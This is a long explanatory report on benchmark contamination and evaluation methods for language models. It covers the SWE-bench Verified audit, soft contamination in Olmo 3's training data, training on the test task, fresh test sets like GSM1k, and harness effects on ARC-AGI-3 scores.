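A method that requires much more computation does better than chance. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on random subsets of a web collection. They could then compare the tested model's loss on any text with the typical losses of models that had trained on that text and models that had not. With 128 comparison models for each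 attack and a single pass over the training set, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained for two passes on half as much text. Membership inference is therefore possible in principle, but nobody outside a large company could train 128 models comparable to a commercial one.

Testing many texts together is a way to strengthen the signal that takes fewer resources. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing methods do work on large models if the tester combines the results for many documents. For example, if the scores follow bell curves and a method has an AUC of 0.55, the average scores of 1,000 benchmark questions and 1,000 unseen ones would differ by about four standard errors, which is strong evidence. With an AUC of 0.51, the difference would be only 0.8 standard errors, too small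 to count as evidence. The unseen questions must also be of the same kind and age as the benchmark's, or the comparison will have the same problem as the one with Wikipedia articles.

Detection is easier for material from later training. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, describes membership inference as markedly more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. But *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* concludes, after examining ten detection methods, that reinforcement learning conceals contamination. If so, a developer could train on a benchmark's questions during later training and leave little evidence for outsiders to find.

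Even a method that reliably detects exact training texts could miss close variants of them. Duan and colleagues took training texts and replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts, the simple loss method flagged only about 2.4% of the altered texts. The replacements made the texts harder to predict, so the method scored them as less likely to be training data than texts the model had never trained on.

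### Two separate faults in SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. In this benchmark, a model gets a description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix. Its solution counts as correct only if the repaired program passes automatic tests that the model cannot see. The audit found contamination, which can raise scores, and faulty tests, which lower them.

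The faulty tests are a separate problem from test questions appearing in training data. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one test required a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

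The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, and OpenAI did not review the other 362 in this audit. The 82 problems with faulty tests make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A programmer who solved every problem correctly but never guessed a hidden requirement would score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so faulty tests may explain much of the recent slowdown in progress on this benchmark.

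OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination by having GPT-5 question them about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct solution, and a separate model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini could recite parts of the description and the fix from a problem's identification number alone.

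This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the material. But OpenAI did not publish the share of the 500 problems that each model could recall, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may not have used it during the test. We therefore can't tell from the audit how many points contamination added.

The two faults can also reinforce each other, because a model that has memorised the original fix can meet requirements that the problem description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter called edit_only, which the tests required but the description did not mention. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, but near the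 top of the range, a model could easily score higher because it has memorised more fixes, even if it is no better at programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's probes found contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### A model for tables

Contamination is easier to trace when developers release their training data. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) examined Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained to predict missing entries in tables. Its developers had released the training data, about 4 million tables with some 100 billion tokens. Gorla and Puduppully searched these tables for rows from the test sets on which the model did best, and found contamination in eight of the top ten sets.

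In the clearest case, the model had to use facts such as a woman's age and number of children to predict whether she had a job. All 753 rows of the test set were in the training data, with the answers, and the model scored 99.6%. Some columns had slightly different names, such as k618 instead of kids618, so a program that looks for identical rows could miss the copies.

Another task was to work out the day of the week from the date of a workout. The search found none of these workouts in the training data, so a filter that compares rows would not have flagged the test set. But 844 records in unrelated tables, including one on transit delays in Toronto, contained both the date 30 November 2021 and the word "Tuesday", and the model could have learned the answer from them. This counts as contamination if the test is meant to show that the model can do calendar arithmetic, but not if it is meant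 to show that the model knows which day of the week that date was.

The study also compared Tabula-8B with a version of Llama 3 trained on general instructions plus 10,000 examples of one type of question, which asks which quarter of a range a number falls in. It measured how far each model's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common answer. On 12 financial test sets with this type of question, Tabula-8B led by 66.1 percentage points and the comparison model by 48.2. On the 14 others, they led by 6.5 and 6.7 points. Training on millions of tables gave Tabula-8B an advantage only where the test data was widely copied on the web.

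Leakage explains less of the results on ordinary classification. Tabula-8B scored 63.5%, compared with 47.7% for the original Llama 3 and 58.6% for a version of it given further training only on general instructions. Gorla and Puduppully attribute 31% of Tabula-8B's improvement over Llama 3 to training on tables, and this share fell only to 27% when they left out five contaminated test sets. They checked only the best results for particular patterns, so other test sets may also be contaminated.

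### What developers disclose, and what "unseen" means

Tabula-8B's developers had disclosed that up to a third of the benchmark tables might be in the training data. They expected this overlap to have little effect, citing earlier work on other kinds of models. The figure was not very informative, because the average effect over a whole benchmark is a poor guide to the effect on a test set whose every row was in the training data.

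Other developers disclose less. Oren and colleagues note that companies often check for overlap with only a few chosen benchmarks, that bugs can make the filters fail, and that some releases include no contamination study. Readers usually have to trust the developer's account. Contamination is easiest to detect when companies release their data. Gorla and Puduppully chose Tabula-8B because its developers had published enough for others to check their work.

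A useful disclosure would include the search method as well as the result. A finding of no overlap is stronger evidence if the developer searched all training data for shared runs of 13 tokens than if it searched only the pretraining data or looked only for matching whole documents. The disclosure should also state whether the developer deleted the matches or only counted them, and how the score changes when the affected questions are left out.

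Even someone with the complete training data has to decide what counts as a match. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target", because a text from outside the training set may overlap heavily with texts inside it, while a lightly edited training text no longer matches the original. A test question can therefore share no 13-token string with the training data and still closely resemble a text in it.

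Showing that a test question is unseen requires a record of everything the model trained on, including post-training data, and a rule for what counts as the same question. Anyone who has both can check the claim and argue about the rule. Outsiders don't have this record for a closed model, so they can report only that a particular method found no trace of the question, unless the question depends on something that nobody could have written down before training ended.

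## Rewritten test questions and gains that stay within one benchmark

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data for semantic duplicates, which are items worded differently from a test item but from which a model can learn enough to solve it. They call training on such items soft contamination. Their rule for what counts as the same question is much broader than the one string filters use.

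For example, one task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that takes two lists and returns true if they have at least one element in common. Olmo 3's training data contains a request for a list of all the elements that two given lists share. Anyone who can write a program for the second task can solve the first by checking whether the result is empty. The two texts share almost no wording, so a string filter would miss the match.

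### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data, about 2.4 million examples, and a 1% sample of its pretraining and midtraining text. They began with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The usual measure of how close two such lists u and v are is

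cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below 0.35 turned out to be duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8. Because even a high similarity did not settle the matter, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged up to 100 close candidates per test question from each part of the training data. A second check then went over the pairs it had flagged.

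The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for about 76% of a set of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

To measure the judge's errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled a sample of pairs themselves and had the judge label each pair ten times. On MBPP, the judge recognised about 96% of the reworded tasks. It missed about one in six pairs in which the training task was a harder task that included the test task, and it labelled 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates.

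With that last error rate, a result of 100% could come about without any real duplicates. If a test question has 100 unrelated candidates and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false duplicate is 1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰, or 99%. But for 90% of MBPP tasks, the single closest candidate was already a duplicate, and a 4.5% error rate can't explain that. On the CodeForces sample, the judge never mistook an unrelated problem for a duplicate, and it missed about 30% of the pairs in which the training problem included the test problem. The search also covered only a hundredth of the pretraining text, so 76% is probably too low by the paper's own standard.

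It is less clear whether that standard is reasonable. Among 2,350 confirmed pairs, 63% of those from CodeForces and 43% of those from MBPP were different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 27% and 30%, respectively, were the same problem reworded or translated into another human or programming language. In one MBPP task, the goal is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its "duplicate", the goal is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but noticing this is arguably the hard part, and a teacher would give a student credit for it.

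The second check was also broader than the definition. It counted a training problem if it provided significant insight needed for a major part of the test problem, even if that insight was not enough to solve the problem. The 76% is therefore best read as the share of test problems for which the training data contained substantial help.

That help may also be wrong. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. Alice wants to eat as many as possible and Bob wants to stop her. Olmo 3's training data contains a reworded version of this problem with a faulty solution, in which the program chooses Bob's moves to help Alice. A model that learned this solution would get the test problem wrong.

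### Filters for meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed what developers had disclosed about filtering test questions out of the training data of nine models or model families, including GPT-4, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers described compares strings, and the researchers argue that such methods miss semantic duplicates. The Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic method but does not describe it.

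Better filters are possible. The researchers trained a mid-sized open model on the judge's MBPP labels. On new pairs, it found 89% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs. However, it probably also learned some of the judge's mistakes.

Some developers have started to check whether training tasks match test questions in meaning when the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, or about 5 million possible pairs, using string matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. A pretraining set has billions of documents, so the same check would take far more computation.

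The search of Olmo 3's data also found that at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic appeared word for word, with their solutions, in the reinforcement learning data. The share was about 70% among puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger. Olmo 3's developers had reported ZebraLogic scores of 18% after training on example answers, 28.4% after training on preferences and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the preference data, although the larger rise, of 10.4 points, came from that stage. They think the copies probably explain the last 4.5 points, but reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without copies, so their contribution is uncertain.

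### Training on half of a benchmark

To test whether training on duplicates of test questions raises scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, trained the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. A model that only memorises answers should improve only on the half whose duplicates it saw. They also tested the model on a control benchmark, a second test meant to measure the same skill. They use "shallow generalisation" to mean a gain that reaches the unseen half but not the control.

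The researchers used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, long stories in which the model has to identify which of two suspects is guilty. Each story comes from a logical outline of motives, means and opportunities. To make a semantic duplicate, the researchers had a model write a new story from the same outline, sometimes after changing clues that did not affect the answer. They reworded the ZebraLogic puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they had a model write alternative solutions and checked that these passed the tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

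| Benchmark and training data | Before training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
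| ZebraLogic, all three changes | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

Only MuSR shows the full pattern clearly. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model had trained on exact copies or on new stories. Accuracy on the control, a set of detective puzzles called True Detective, stayed flat.

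Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic hardly helped, and making all three changes at once lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest that these puzzles and their worked answers had become too different from the originals. The results on this benchmark are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had trained on about half of the puzzles before the experiment, including many in the "unseen" half.

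Training on exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half of MBPP and 2.4 on the unseen half, so the model mostly learned to recall answers. Training on alternative solutions raised the score less on the seen half and more on the unseen half, but it also added nearly 12 points on the control, another set of programming tasks called HumanEval. Using the published standard errors, the gain on HumanEval is about 2.2 standard errors and the gain on the unseen half of MBPP only 1.5, so the evidence that the training helped with other programming tasks is slightly stronger than the evidence that it helped with unseen MBPP tasks. An earlier draft, posted online as *soft contamination*, suggests that the varied solutions forced the model to learn something more general.

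Training on exact copies during pretraining has had a more limited effect. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 344 million weights on web text that included different numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, but the researchers attribute the improvement to memorisation rather than generalisation. This resembles the result for exact copies of MBPP more than the one for MuSR. However, the models were very small and were not trained on worked answers from a stronger model.

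### Why the score on the unseen half rises

The training stories in the MuSR experiment duplicate mysteries only in the seen half, so the gain on the unseen half cannot come from training on reworded versions of its questions. For the unseen half, the stories are other mysteries of the same kind, and training on entirely new mysteries might have worked just as well.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on the texts in Olmo 3's data most similar to MuSR, and its accuracy barely changed. This rules out the idea that any vaguely related text would help. But even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found none that resembled a MuSR mystery. A better comparison would be a model trained on mysteries written from new outlines, with answers by the same teacher.

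The teacher seems to matter a great deal, since the small models scored just below whichever model wrote their worked answers. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the answers for the main experiment, scores 91.6% on the mysteries, and the models trained on its answers reached about 86% to 88%. GPT-4.1 mini scores 84%, and the models trained on its answers reached 81% to 83%. The small models probably learned a way of working through this kind of story, for instance by checking each suspect's motive, means and opportunity in turn.

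If so, the model learned something that works on new cases, although perhaps only on a narrow range of them. The controls test how narrow that range is, but two of the three are weak. Olmo 3 scored close to what guessing would give on True Detective, so the puzzles may have been too hard to reveal a moderate improvement. The scores are also imprecise, each with a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of five points.

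The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level questions. Getting better at logic puzzles would not obviously help with those questions, so a flat score is little evidence of whether the skill would carry over to other logic puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and call the flat scores weak evidence against transfer. They recommend choosing a control on which the model already scores well above chance. HumanEval fits that description best of their three controls, and it is the only one on which the score rose.

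### A more realistic amount of contamination

In those experiments, the model trained almost entirely on duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with a proportion of duplicates estimated from Olmo 3's data. For MBPP, 40% of the texts they sampled from the 0.1% most similar to a test question were semantic duplicates of it. In a collection of 2 million texts, the most similar 0.1% is 2,000 texts, so each test question would have 800 duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts.

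They took 10,000 ordinary post-training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 mysteries. The other 125 were the unseen half. They trained three pretrained models on this mixture, on the original 10,000 examples, and on a version with exact copies in place of the semantic duplicates. After ten passes, the accuracy on the unseen half was as follows, in per cent:

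| Model | Before training | Clean examples | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. The earlier draft reported 13 to 19 points for the same comparison, so the exact size of the effect is not very reliable.

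The Olmo 3 result is the least reliable. The model trained on clean examples scored 57.4% after five passes, slightly ahead of the contaminated one, but then fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing randomly between the two suspects. If we compare each model's better score, the gap shrinks from 11.4 points to 5. The clean Qwen models didn't decline like this, and the contaminated Qwen3.5 was already 12.6 points ahead after five passes, so the overall finding doesn't depend on Olmo 3.

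A larger problem is that the "natural" rate comes from a different benchmark, MBPP, which consists of beginners' exercises of a kind that is common on the web. The whole search found only a few duplicates of each CodeForces problem and none for MuSR. The experiment shows what could happen if murder mysteries with logical outlines became as common in training data as questions about sorting a list, but it can't show that contamination has inflated any model's actual MuSR score.

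The total share of duplicates in the MuSR experiment may also be unrealistically high. One ordinary text about lists can duplicate several MBPP tasks at once, so the rates for individual tasks overlap. The MuSR rates don't overlap, and mysteries made up a twentieth of all training examples. A developer who deliberately included that many would be training the model to solve mysteries.

But the estimate may be too low for some commercial models. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that developers now often rewrite their training text on purpose, which can add many semantic duplicates.

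### Preparing models for a type of test

A developer can also raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the type of question the benchmark contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It includes adding question-and-answer pairs to the pretraining data and choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. They do not regard it as cheating, since developers want models that can answer questions. But it makes comparisons between models misleading if some have had much more of it than others.

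They tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion weights on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · new

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023, by which time developers had begun to report such preparation, and 0 for the others. θ is therefore the average lead of the newer models at equal computation, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

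Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same material and tested them again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to half a point on both tests. As a check, they trained only some of the older models on this material, which gave those models a lead over the other older models of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then trained both groups on the material, that lead vanished.

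They also distinguished preparation from memorised answers by asking multiple-choice questions in two ways. The first lists the options with letters and asks the model for a letter. The second shows only the question and takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models led by 12 and 11 points with lettered options but had no significant lead with the second method. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led with both. Their lead on MMLU also disappeared without the letters, so much of it reflected skill at answering multiple-choice questions rather than greater knowledge.

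A lack of preparation can even make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Unprepared models did no better than guessing on MMLU until about 10²² operations of pretraining. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, models began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth as much. The smaller models had evidently learned some of the answers but could not yet give them in the required format.

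Practice with the format could also plausibly explain the gains on unseen MuSR mysteries. It complicates the use of control benchmarks too. Multiple-choice training on other benchmarks still removed the differences on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so a gain can spread to a control benchmark just because both tests ask for answers in the same form. HumanEval and MBPP both ask for short Python functions, so the rise on HumanEval may partly reflect practice at writing them rather than a broader ability to program.

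Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose their method as a general correction. Testers would give every model the same, sufficient amount of task training before comparing them. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't try to ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it. The same approach could show what caused the 10-point lead in the MuSR experiment. If the lead disappeared after researchers trained the clean and contaminated models on the same large set of new mysteries, it was due to practice. If it remained on the seen half, the contaminated model had also memorised something about those cases.

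The correction requires enough suitable training material and either the model's weights or a service for training it further. It is also harder to interpret for mathematics than for multiple-choice questions. Training on 100,000 multiple-choice questions may mainly teach a model to pick a letter, but 600,000 maths problems can teach it mathematics. If they did, the older models caught up on GSM8K by learning what the newer ones already knew, and the newer models' original lead was a real difference in ability.

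When every model gets the same preparation, the score measures how well each one does after training for a known type of task. That is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model to that task anyway, but someone who wants to know how a model would handle a task its developers did not anticipate has to test it without that preparation.

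## Tests made of material no model could have read

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, but they can test the model on questions first written after its training ended. The model cannot have trained on those exact questions, though it may still have trained on very similar ones. Some ways of making new tests reduce this problem more than others.

### Fresh copies of an old test

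One method is to write new questions modelled on a public benchmark and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used. Their new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. In one, someone buys six shares at $40 each, and the task is to find the share price that would give a total profit of $24.

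The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a quality audit. The team dropped another 170 to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, because models do worse with larger numbers.

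As a test of whether the new problems matched the old ones, 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in each group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, only 1.6 standard errors above the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets, though they probably solve too few problems for a difference to show.

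The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 percentage points. For a model that gets 80% right on two sets of this size, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to 3 points, well short of 8. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised some of those questions. The relationship was only moderate (r² = 0.36).

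The scores of the strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, barely dropped. Their developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or the models may have learned arithmetic so well that having seen the questions before made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Even models that had memorised something could solve new problems, and Phi-2, which lost 6 points, still solved over half of them.

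GSM1k rules out recall of particular questions as the explanation for a good score. It does not correct for preparation, because a model that has practised on 600,000 maths problems will be just as well prepared for new problems of the same type. It also does not exclude semantic duplicates, since thousands of published exercises have the same structure as the one about shares. Testers who don't control the training data can therefore use a fresh copy of a benchmark as a held-out sample, but not as a held-out domain.

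### Questions from after the cutoff

A model's cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. Some benchmarks record when each question was published, so that testers can use only those published after the cutoff. LiveCodeBench, for example, does this with problems from programming contests. Testers then don't need to write their own questions, but they do have to trust the developer's stated cutoff and make sure that it covers post-training as well.

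A fair comparison of two models can only use questions that are newer than both models' cutoffs. Each new model has a later cutoff, so fewer of the existing questions can be used to test it. Suppose the contests supply 50 suitable problems a month and the newer model's cutoff was four months ago. That leaves 200 problems, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 9.6 points. Waiting another year would bring the total to 800 and narrow the margin to 4.8 points, but by then few people may be interested in either model.

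A model may do worse on problems from after its training cutoff because it memorised the earlier ones or because the later ones are harder. A second model with a cutoff before both sets of problems can help to distinguish these explanations. If its score falls by the same amount from the earlier set to the later one, memorisation is unlikely to explain the first model's drop, because the second model trained on neither set.

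Programming problems written after a model was trained can still be of a familiar kind, because contest organisers reuse standard algorithms in new stories. Spiesberger and colleagues found substantial help in Olmo 3's training data for about 76% of the CodeForces problems they checked. The same data would probably help with many of the problems in a contest held next week.

Forecasting questions provide a stronger guarantee. If a tester asks in March who will win an election in June, the answer doesn't exist yet, so even a model with a search engine can't look it up. However, the model may have read about the pattern behind the answer, such as how often similar events happen. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. If a tenth of the events in a set of questions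 happen, a program that always answers 10% gets an average of 0.09, and one that always answers 50% gets 0.25. The first program uses no information about particular events, so a good score is meaningful only in comparison with simple rules like this one. The tester also has to wait for the events before calculating the scores.

### Altered and generated problems

A program can produce new questions much faster than people can. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal by Srivastava and colleagues to write each benchmark question as a function that fills in new numbers for every test, so that no version is used twice. GSM-Symbolic similarly uses templates based on GSM8K in which names and numbers vary.

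In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If he instead writes 5 pages to 4 friends three times a week, the answer is 3,120. A model that has memorised "624" fails the second version, but one that has learned to multiply the three numbers by 52 whenever it reads about James gets every version right, even if it can't solve any other problem. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticise such variations for covering only a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

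A larger number of versions can also create false confidence. A test with 100 templates and 50 versions of each has 5,000 questions, for which Hoeffding's formula would give a margin of 1.9 points. But if a model tends to get all the versions of a template right or all of them wrong, the test is hardly more informative than one with 100 questions, for which the margin is 13.6 points.

Models may score lower on altered problems because the alteration made the problems harder, not because the models had memorised the originals. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models solved problems with small numbers but failed on otherwise identical ones with large numbers. If a program replaces 3 pages with 347, some of the drop comes from harder multiplication. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched the size of the answers in GSM1k. They say Srivastava and colleagues' results suggest substantial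 contamination of the MATH test even for the leading models of the time, but harder arithmetic could also explain part of those results.

Counterfactual tasks change a rule instead of the numbers. For example, 45 + 38 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic and 84 in base nine, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. Most of the sums on the web are in base ten, so a model that relies on remembered sums should do much worse in base nine, while one that understands carrying should adapt. But most people would also be slower and make more mistakes in base nine, even though they understand addition, so a model's drop in accuracy is hard to interpret unless people have taken the same test. A developer who knows about the test can also generate millions of sums in base nine and train the model on them, which makes the task no longer unusual.

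### Secret games

Testers can instead keep their questions secret. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The Foundation kept the puzzles it used for official scores private.

The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that keeping the test puzzles private was not enough. They resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of these, the model would find little in a private puzzle that differed from its training data. The Foundation believes this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning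 from Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which the model matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The passage is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

The third version consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions or stated goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided anything too similar to existing video games. As a rough rule, they considered two of their own games probably too alike if one program that could play both was less than about half as long as two separate programs combined. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different in kind.

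This rule measures how much the games differ from one another. Nobody outside an AI company can apply it to the games the company trains on, so it can't establish that a private game is new to a particular model.

The score for each level is

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient person needed and a is the number the model needed, with a cap for very efficient play. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of each game, with 3.7 times as many actions as a person, would therefore score 0.5%. That was the best score at the release in March 2026, by Claude Opus 4.6. The Foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people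 who tried each game finished it.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September using the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can keep from one move to the next. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long records of play. Astra's best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%.

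| Reasoning effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The private games were equally unfamiliar on both harnesses, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. Astra could evidently work out the rules of nearly every game, but on the standard harness it often failed to keep track of what it had found out. ARC Prize considers this fair to test because it thinks a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes. However, 62.7% is far too low as an estimate of the share of new situations that Astra could understand.

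Having two harnesses also makes it easy to exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were retained reasoning and compression.

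A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is still remarkable, and it has two quite different explanations. One is that models became much better at learning unfamiliar rules. The scoring would magnify this improvement, since halving the number of actions quadruples the score for a level, and a model stuck on the second level gets nothing for the later ones. ARC Prize also found that success was close to all or nothing, and that once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. On the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

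The other explanation is that developers trained their models on similar games. Developers could study three public games from July 2025 and 25 from March 2026, and generate thousands more. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because OpenAI has not published Astra's training data. Such training is less effective for the private games because they differ from the public ones. A harness that researchers built around three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. But thousands of generated games would cover far more kinds of rule than those three.

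Later results fit both explanations. ARC Prize's *Results* shows scores of 97% to 100% in October and November for new models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, apparently obtained with provider adapters. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report (Faisal, 2026), gives standard-harness scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The three companies may have reached the same general ability at about the same time, or they may all have practised for the same famous test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% and 78.1% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI in October but only 5.81% on the third, so skill at the grid puzzles in the first two versions is not enough for the games in the third.

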